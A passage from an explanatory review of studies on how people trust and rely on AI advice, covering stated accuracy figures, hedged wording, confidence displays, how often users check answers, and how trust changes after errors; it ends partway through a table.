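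Whether people were right to trust the observed accuracy over the stated accuracy depends on how far apart the two were. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of 20 cases right, so an observed 80% was a weak reason to reject a stated 90%. Its chance of getting 11 or fewer right is only about one in 17,000, so people who saw 55% had strong reason to disregard the stated figure. Recent cases also deserve extra weight if the model's new task may differ from the one it was tested on.

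The high stated figures helped on the first of the two measures. Only 3.4% of participants in the first experiment were at least as accurate as the model in the first half, so nearly everyone stood to gain by following it more. But a false figure would presumably have had the same influence. The experiments don't show whether disclosure helped people spot the model's errors, because Yin and colleagues counted how often people followed the model overall, not how often they followed it when it was right.

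Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, tested false accuracy figures as well as true ones. They asked people to say whether pictures of faces were real or computer-generated. Each picture came with a verdict from an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. A sentence above the picture gave the AI's accuracy as 60% or 90%, whether or not that was true.

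| AI's true accuracy | Stated accuracy | People agreed with the AI | People were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

Agreement was three or four points higher when the stated accuracy was higher. Boyd and colleagues read this as a sign that people took the figure into account. But each group had only 50 people, and individuals varied so much that chance could easily explain a gap of this size.

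Boyd and colleagues also conclude that people can recognise an accurate AI without being told its accuracy, because participants agreed with the better AI about six percentage points more often. Part of that gap would appear even if everyone ignored the AI. People working alone were right about 56% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would agree with an AI that is 60% accurate in 51% of cases, and with one that is 90% accurate in 55%.

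The clearest result is that people made little use of good advice. People who were truthfully told that the AI was right 90% of the time got 65% of the pictures right, when they could have got 90% by copying its answers.

Merely stating an accuracy may also influence people. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive. Higher stated accuracies generally led to more trust in the machine's predictions, but even a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers, led to more trust than no figure. The effect nearly disappeared when the experimenters also expressed the 50% as a frequency, which suggests that people hadn't thought about what the percentage meant.

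Other experiments found no clear effect. Yin and colleagues found that people told that a model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like people given no figure. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another experiment on spotting deceptive text, adding guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly increase trust. People in that experiment trusted the machine's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, but this reflects their own reading of the texts, because the stated accuracy was the same for every text.

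Difficulty understanding percentages doesn't seem to be the only reason people misjudge how much to rely on AI. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy. Familiar analogies could make it easier to understand, but better understanding didn't necessarily lead to better reliance or better results.

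### What people expected beforehand

Telling people an error rate gives them new information only if they expected a different one. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) measured such expectations in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw GPT-4's guess for each transcript and could switch to it or keep their own.

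GPT-4 was right about 56% of the time overall. The researchers chose transcripts so that each advisor was right in one, two or three cases out of five. Half the participants learned their advisor's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| Advisor's accuracy | Accuracy disclosed | Switched to the AI's guess | Final guesses right | Change from first guesses, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 |
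| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | about 0 |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | +10 |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | +10 |

When participants weren't told the error rate, they switched to their advisor's answer about equally often whichever advisor they had. They expected the advisor to be right about three times in five, which was accurate only for the best one. Disclosing the error rate significantly reduced switching to the two worse advisors' answers, but made no significant difference with the best advisor.

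Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A person switches if she expects the AI to be more accurate than she is. Learning the AI's true accuracy therefore changes her decision only if her estimate of her own accuracy lies between the accuracy she expected of the AI and its true accuracy. A voter who believes she is right 80% of the time and expects 99% from an assistant will still defer to it if she learns that it is right 95% of the time, but she should stop if she learns that it is right 70% of the time. A surprising error rate is more likely to change her decision because it is more likely to put the AI's accuracy on the other side of her estimate of her own.

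It is less certain that disclosure prevented harm than the switching rates suggest. With the worst advisor, the two groups ended up almost equally accurate, at 26% and 25%. The uninformed group fell five points below its first guesses and the informed group didn't, which suggests a benefit, but the informed group had also started about six points lower. The disclosed figure also described the same five transcripts that participants were shown. An error rate from someone else's test questions would be a much weaker guide.

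People did not use the best advisor well, even after reading its accuracy. Their own first guesses were right about 37% of the time, so they should have switched to its answer whenever they disagreed, which would have made them right 60% of the time. They got only 46% right, probably because they thought their own guesses were as accurate as the advisor's, at about 60%. Overestimating themselves did more harm than their mistaken beliefs about the AI, which the experimenters had corrected.

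There is also little sign that participants knew when to switch. Assuming their errors were independent of the AI's, participants with the best advisor would have been only about two points less accurate if they had switched just as often but at random. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

Yin and colleagues' results also suggest that people compare the model's accuracy with their own. In the first 20 cases, some participants scored higher than the model's stated accuracy but lower than the model actually did. After seeing both scores, they tended to follow the model more. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend that people try a task themselves before using a model, to find out how good they are at it. Most users of an assistant never do this, so they don't have an error rate of their own to compare with the assistant's.

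Expectations also differ between tasks. Dzindolet's students trusted an aid at first, before they had ever used it, and some researchers think people generally start out expecting automation to be almost perfect. But the speed-dating participants who were given no accuracy figure behaved like those who had read that it was 60% or 70%, and the game-show participants expected 60%. Being told the same error rate could therefore make a user more confident about one kind of question and less confident about another.

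The game-show experiment is the closest of these to the voter's situation because the advice came from a language model. But participants saw only which contestant GPT-4 had picked. They couldn't ask it questions, read a fluent explanation that might have outweighed the number, or look up the truth. A voter who expected 99% accuracy and learns that an assistant is right 86% of the time may sensibly still prefer its answers to her own, but start checking them. An experiment that records only whether people switch wouldn't detect that change.

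### How experience competes with the figure

Stated accuracy influences people most before they have seen a machine at work. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence did, especially after they had seen how it performed.

Experience with an AI can also outweigh a careful introduction to it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 pictures of skin lesions. Every introduction gave the AI's overall accuracy, but the rest of the content varied. One version demonstrated that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment. The researchers also divided participants among five sets of pictures, and the AI did better on some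 sets than on others.

The set people saw explained far more of the variation in their judgments than the introduction they had read. Only the demonstration of the AI's limitations reliably affected how closely their trust in single assessments matched its performance. Their judgments didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not surprising because they never learned the true diagnoses. They were reacting to how the assessments looked, including whether the scores on the screen agreed with each other. They also only rated their trust, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on the advice.

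Even when people can see every error, their trust depends on more than the number of errors. In Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), 153 people reviewed 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly marked all the human faces. Every participant saw mistakes in 18 of them. Some participants only said whether each picture was right or wrong, while others also corrected the mistakes, believing that the system would learn from them. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and rated it as less accurate, even when it was improving. Fixing an error probably makes it more memorable.

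An assistant's users are not shown which answers were wrong, and the errors are not obvious. A voter will find out that a deadline was wrong only if she checks it or misses the real one, so most of the wrong answers she receives will add to her impression that the assistant is reliable. If she has read that it gets one election answer in seven wrong, she will be weighing that figure against dozens of answers that all looked right.

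## Whether stated confidence changes what users do

A published error rate is the same for every answer, and the voter has to remember it. If the assistant instead writes "I'm not sure, but I think the deadline is October 5", she learns about the doubt when she needs to and knows which answer it concerns. The pilots who could see an icing aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, which is some reason to expect stated confidence to work better than a single error rate.

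Stated confidence can change what the voter believes about an answer, whether she accepts it, and how well she tells right answers from wrong ones. The first two can change without the third. The assistant that gets 860 of 1,000 answers right expresses doubt about 200, of which 120 are wrong. If she checks those 200, and checking always reveals the truth, she finds 120 of the 140 errors. If the assistant had expressed doubt about 200 random answers, she would check just as many but find only about 28 errors.

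### Answers without a stated confidence

When an assistant doesn't state its confidence, users have to guess from the text how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this in two experiments with 301 Americans. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

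In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The table compares how well people's estimates and the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Answers right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
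| GPT-4o (small version) | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence helped indicate which answers were wrong, but very little of that information reached the participants. Participants also overestimated the answers' accuracy, which accounted for most of the calibration error of about 0.29 in their estimates for GPT-3.5. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

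The overestimate may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models did worse than usual, and participants had no way of knowing this. But this doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own confidence distinguished them much better on the same questions.

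The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers that came with longer text, but they were no better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies. So if the assistant adds a paragraph about election law to a wrong deadline, the voter will probably find the date more believable, though the paragraph doesn't help her judge whether it is right.

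People also rely on a plain statement almost as much as on one that expresses certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people played a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. They saw each question and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They relied on it 89% of the time when it expressed certainty, 86% when it answered plainly, and 10% when it expressed doubt.

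Models seldom hedge, perhaps partly because people dislike hedging. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings and scores a language model's responses during training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. In the ratings used to train it, doubt appeared in 5.0% of the responses that people rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. The difference is small and the data is several years old, but if developers train assistants on such preferences, they may be removing wording that would make users check the answers.

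### How people read "likely" and "I'm not sure"

People are less confident in an answer when it expresses doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". This held for all three models and both kinds of question.

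Phrases between certainty and doubt are harder to interpret. These are some of the reliance rates from the trivia game:

| Opening words of the reply | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so the order of neighbouring phrases means little. But readers did disagree about the phrases in the middle of the ranking. After "I believe it's", 16 people relied on the answer and 9 wanted to look it up.

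Psychologists have studied such phrases since at least the 1980s. According to *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the main finding is that each person interprets the phrases fairly consistently, but interpretations vary greatly between people. An average, such as the 85% that people attach to "very likely", hides this variation.

Differences in how people interpret a word like "likely" can change what they should do. Suppose one voter takes it to mean 80% and another takes it to mean 60%. With the same $5 check as before and a mistake that costs $20, checking is worthwhile above a 28% chance of error. The first voter should accept the answer and the second should check it, even though both reasoned correctly.

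The same person may also react differently to a phrase depending on the context. Zhou and colleagues ran three further experiments, with 50 people each, in which participants played a similar game with several agents. Participants relied less on answers with a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when the agent usually expressed certainty than when it usually expressed doubt. They also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation.

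When an agent began with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", reliance rose by 1.7 percentage points on average. Participants who saw the greeting agent as more competent relied on it more, by up to 30%, but this correlation doesn't show that greetings cause such large changes.

Participants in these games never saw the agent's answer, so they could judge only by the wording and the question. The wording may matter less to a voter who reads a full reply, because she has other things to consider. Still, the results suggest that developers could not solve the problem by giving each phrase a fixed probability. If an assistant used "I believe" only for answers with a 70% chance of being right, users would still interpret it according to their own habits and the assistant's usual tone.

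### Whether doubt leads to better decisions

Users' beliefs about a model's answers should become more accurate if its wording matches its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation, using data from their second experiment. Its 179 participants had seen confident, moderate and doubtful wording regardless of the model's internal confidence. The researchers kept only the responses in which wording and confidence happened to match, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with low internal confidence.

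In these matching cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and told right answers from wrong ones better than people who had seen ordinary explanations. This held for all three models. But nobody used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on the match or begin to ignore it.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change how many questions the participants themselves got right. After estimating the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question, they chose their own answer, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

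We should expect this when people can't look anything up. Suppose the voter learns that the assistant's choice among four options has only a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average. Unless she has a reason to prefer one of them, the assistant's choice is still her best guess. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps her only if she can check it, leave the question open, or limit the damage from an error.

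In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and allowed them to use any source. Most participants also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, which they were free to check. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of the answers were wrong.

One group saw AI answers without hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group had no AI. The hedges appeared on random answers, so they didn't indicate which ones were wrong.

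| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Final answers right | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 3.95 | 64% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 3.80 | 68% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 3.66 | 73% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58% | – | 74% | – |

(People without the AI "agreed" with it when they happened to give the same answer.)

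In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges were significantly less confident in the AI than people who saw no hedges, agreed with it less and got more questions right. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so rejecting more of them at random would not have raised accuracy. People who saw the hedges must have been better at choosing which answers to reject, and a further analysis suggests they accepted fewer wrong ones.

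Because the hedges were random, this improvement must have come from the participants' own knowledge and research. In the group with first-person hedges, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google".

The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. Participants in that group were right about equally often on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%). If the hedges had helped only by prompting people to check the hedged answers, accuracy on those answers should have been noticeably higher.

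People who saw first-person hedges did about as well as people who had no AI. The hedges undid most of the harm from an assistant that was wrong half the time, but they did not make it useful.

It is less clear that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, although readers often understand the result that way. Only first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. When hedged and unhedged answers were compared within each group, agreement even fell more with impersonal hedges. It dropped from 85% to 71% with an impersonal hedge and from 80% to 73% with a first-person hedge, and the latter drop was not significant.

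First-person hedges did reduce people's desire to use the system again, and the two kinds of hedge differed significantly on this measure. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they have the best evidence behind them. Microsoft nonetheless recommends them in its design guidance, citing this experiment. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test such measures with their actual users.

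### Doubt about single words and steps

A reply often contains several claims, and the assistant may be sure of some but not others. If the voter asks how to register, the assistant might describe the form correctly and get the deadline wrong. With one warning for the whole reply, she wouldn't know which claim to check, so showing confidence for each claim seems better.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing users a model's uncertainty. The 192 participants, who all had degrees and some experience of language models, answered eight medical questions with help from a small GPT-4o model that was right on half of them. They could follow links in the model's replies or search the web. One group saw no sign of the model's confidence. Another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole reply, and a third saw a diagram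 with a score for each step of the reasoning. The last group saw each word marked with a red background according to how low a probability the model had assigned it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the reply | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
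| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small improvement, but all three groups with confidence information scored slightly lower than the group without it.

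It is surprising that marking doubtful words would increase agreement. This may be because most words in a reply are highly probable, so most of the text stays unmarked, and users may take the lack of marking as approval. Word probabilities also depend on phrasing, so a model may give similar probabilities to "must" and "should" but a high probability to a false date.

When people saw scores for each step, the share of questions on which they clicked a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. They agreed with the model about as often as people who saw no scores, but they said they had relied on it more and were less sure of their own answers. One participant explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

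Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without consulting other sources. Skipping those sources could be a benefit if it saved time without causing errors. Accuracy hardly changed, but people did not finish significantly faster, and scores from the same model cannot replace an outside source.

The three displays also used different measures of confidence. The highlighting used word probabilities, whereas the other two used scores that the model stated. The researchers argue that this reflects how such displays work in practice, since each level of detail needs its own method. But the results compare each display combined with its measure, not the displays alone, and a better measure might have changed the outcome for any of them.

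A small study suggests that detail helps more when the display also shows people what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people long AI-written texts, such as biographies, and asked them to prepare the texts for a teammate. Participants could check only five statements in each text. In one version, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. The other version, called U-Lens, listed the doubtful details in order of priority, described how each might be wrong and suggested a way to check it.

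People spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on error-free statements when they used the sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they used U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. But they were not significantly better at judging whether the statements they checked were correct (73% with U-Lens and 63% with the labels). Six people said that following the U-Lens list fragmented their reading or might make them overlook what it left out. For the voter, a list that put the deadline first would be more useful than a reply with a dozen shaded sentences, but only if the system rated the deadline as uncertain.

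### What people take "confidence" to mean

A percentage avoids the vagueness of words like "likely", but people may still disagree about what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence. Some thought "85% confidence" was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of the answer came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations during their interview.

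One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". If the voter understands 85% this way, she has no reason to look up the deadline. If she understands it as the chance that the date is right, she knows that relying on it carries a 15% chance of missing the real deadline, so she may look it up.

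Eight young people are too few to show how common each interpretation is. But Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, which shows that a confidence label may do little to change people's judgments. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug, for instance, gave a starting dose five times too high.

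Some participants saw no sign of confidence, and another group saw only icons for sources. Others saw high or low confidence expressed through a label, a percentage, a speech bubble, or wording that suggested how much sources agreed. As in the medical experiment with hedges, the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and of answers shown with low confidence at 3.62. The difference is statistically reliable because the experiment was so large, but it is only about a sixth of the standard deviation in people's ratings. The percentages shown were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. If people had adopted those figures and spread them evenly over the scale, their ratings would have differed by more than two points. How confidence was displayed made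 no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

Right answers got an average rating of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. So labels unrelated to accuracy affected ratings about as much as accuracy did. Participants had at least thirty seconds to read the answer, but they apparently couldn't judge most of it for themselves. The experiment can't show whether accurate labels would have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, because the labels were accurate only by chance. It also measured only what people believed, since they had no decision to make and no way to look anything up.

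People's stated preferences can also differ from their reactions. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, before people learned whether the chatbot's answer was right, those who saw a percentage trusted it less than those who saw a label. Afterward, the type of display made no detectable difference.

### How often people check

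Confidence levels can prevent mistakes only if people act on them, usually by checking the doubtful answers. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, in a poll run by YouGov in May 2025. Of these, 94.7% said they checked answers sometimes but not always, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. About 81% recalled getting false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past month.

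People mostly checked the chatbot's answers by looking for more information online, reading the sources it provided, or seeing what others had written about the topic. The least common methods were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. Few people are therefore likely to see a confidence level unless the assistant gives one unprompted.

The most common reasons for checking were to be sure of the information for oneself (59%) and to be sure of it before passing it on (52%). Only 39% gave the importance of the subject as a reason. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a medical question, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and travel.

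These figures probably overstate how much people check. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw AI answers said they had based between 64% and 72% of their final answers on reading the linked sources, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. One participant explained that it seemed enough for a link's title to give the same answer as the AI. Others may have overestimated how much they had checked, and people answering a survey about the past month could even more easily make that mistake.

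### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in whether the stated confidence contained real information and in what people could do about their doubts. The table leaves out the REL-A.I. games and U-Lens, which did not compare answers with and without stated confidence.

| Experiment | Did confidence track correctness? | Could people check or defer? | Effect on beliefs about the AI's answers | Effect on decisions |
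|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues, matched wording | Partly | No | More accurate | No more questions right |
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | No | Yes | Less confident | More questions right |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | No clear change | No more questions right |
| Warren and colleagues | No | No | Slight change | Not measured |

Stated confidence helps users only to the extent that it tracks accuracy. In a second version of the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people played 50 rounds in which the agent always expressed certainty when it was right and doubt when it was wrong. After each round, they learned whether they had chosen correctly. By the later rounds they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones, and over the whole game they chose correctly 97% of the time.

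The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which makes the result look somewhat better than it was. Still, it shows that people can use a perfect signal when they get feedback. Users of real assistants have neither a perfect signal nor feedback after each answer.

Random hedges improved people's answers because readers could search the web, which had the information the hedges lacked. People who read the more informative matched wording knew better which answers were doubtful, but their answers did not improve because they had no means of replacing the doubtful ones. The best conditions would combine accurate doubts, which show people where to look, with a reliable source. The medical experiment with highlighted words offered such a source, but Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's stated doubts may have been poor.

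Stated confidence should change a decision only if it moves the chance of an error past the point where checking becomes worthwhile, and that point depends on the stakes. If a mistake costs $200, checking is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 2.8%, so the voter should check an answer whether its stated confidence is 85% or 30%. If a mistake costs $20, she should accept the 85% answer and check the 30% one.

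An experiment on a serious question could therefore find that confidence levels have no effect on checking, because people sensibly check every answer. Participants in the screenshot experiment rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics, and the gap was about as large as the one between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. One interviewee wanted 100% confidence before relying on an answer about a drug. No assistant can honestly offer that, but it is close to a threshold of 97.2%.

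How an assistant expresses doubt also matters, though the evidence doesn't favour one form over all others. A hedge at the start of an answer is hard to miss. A diagram of the reasoning may hold readers' attention so well that they don't look elsewhere, and coloured words can be hard to interpret. Links to sources have had mixed effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also one in which citations increased trust even when the support for an answer was weak.

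All of these experiments used a far higher share of wrong answers than a user of a current assistant is likely to meet. When half of the answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong, a person who reverses some of them at random loses nothing on average. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, about 95 of every 100 random reversals turn a right answer into a wrong one. Hedges that make people less willing to accept answers in general could therefore look harmless or even helpful in a laboratory and still make the voter's decisions worse. With an assistant that accurate, she benefits from a hedge mainly if it appears on one of the few wrong answers and she then looks up the answer instead of guessing.

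## How trust changes after errors

Suppose the voter has compared 200 of an assistant's answers with official sources and found 10 of them wrong, so she expects an error rate of 5%. Today she finds another wrong date. She learns very little from this error, even if it makes her feel like giving up on the assistant, because she already expected about one answer in twenty to be wrong.

### How much one error should count

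Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, puts a number on this. In its simplest form here, her estimate of the error rate is the share of wrong answers so far, and one more error changes it as follows:

10/200 = 5.0% → 11/201 ≈ 5.5%

Half a percentage point is much less than the margin of error of about three points on her original estimate. It also doesn't change what she should do. If a mistake costs $200 and a check costs $5, she should still check whenever the chance of an error is above 2.8%.

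She should react more strongly if she has less evidence. If she had checked only 20 answers and found one wrong, a second error would raise her estimate from 5% to 9.5%. A wrong answer reported in the news should count for less than one she finds in a random check, because when an assistant has millions of users, reporters can find an example at almost any error rate. An error about the drainage board should barely change her estimate if she already knows that the assistant gets 41% of obscure questions wrong.

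The same arithmetic makes trust slow to recover. After the eleventh error, she needs 19 right answers in a row to bring her estimate back to 5% (11/220). So people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly aren't necessarily being unreasonable. But someone who gives up at the first error will almost never keep a good assistant. An assistant with a 5% error rate is more likely than not to make at least one error in its first 14 answers.

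### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied whether people still use a statistical model after seeing its mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people used business students' application data to predict how well the students had done. Before the main task, some saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw how those turned out, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. In two of the other studies, the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers.

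The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students, and nearly twice as large in forecasts about the states. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing the human forecasts did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its forecasts. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

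Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. In the largest study, those with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. But they also overestimated themselves, expecting 17 and getting about 2. To choose well, they only needed to know which forecaster was better. Among people who still expected more exact answers from the model than from themselves, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. Lower expectations of the model can't fully explain this difference.

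These participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them at least slightly off, so the studies don't show how people react to a single error. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's earlier errors became smaller. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

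Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, while those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. In a later experiment with the airline task, 88% bet on the algorithm over another participant, and 66% bet on it over themselves. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict one of their results, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

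Both findings can be true because they concern different stages of use. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had seen no results when they decided how far to trust the algorithm. In the earlier studies, people who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent. The drop from 88% to 66% suggests a second reason, that people are particularly reluctant to give up their own judgment. A voter may therefore start out trusting an assistant more than she trusts a neighbour, then turn against it after seeing it make a few mistakes.

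### Errors that users don't see

She can only react that way if she notices the mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people talk to a language model and may or may not find out whether it was right. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

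When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance was high in the early conversations and fell only when feedback revealed errors.

These questions were unusually hard to judge without help. In a preliminary test, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. But the voter would also find a wrong deadline hard to spot, and her trust may even rise as she keeps using the assistant. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model, and within one session their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points per exchange on a seven-point scale.

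Feedback can also lower trust and performance. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people who saw the outcomes of an accurate system's predictions generally trusted it more and performed better over time. But when they had followed the system and its prediction turned out to be further off than their own, they trusted it less on the next task and did worse. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

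### Confidently wrong answers

An error may reduce trust more if the assistant sounded sure. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a confidence percentage. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were right. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

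Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this calibrated, but strictly it isn't, because answers given with 60% confidence were always right, rather than 60% of the time. After ten such questions, one group saw five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%. The remaining 45 questions were normal again.

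This group went on to bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no confident errors. They also judged the AI's answers correctly less often, 78% of the time compared with 89%. Five right answers with very low confidence did less harm to trust. A follow-up experiment varied the number of confident errors:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings per question |
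|---|---|---|---|
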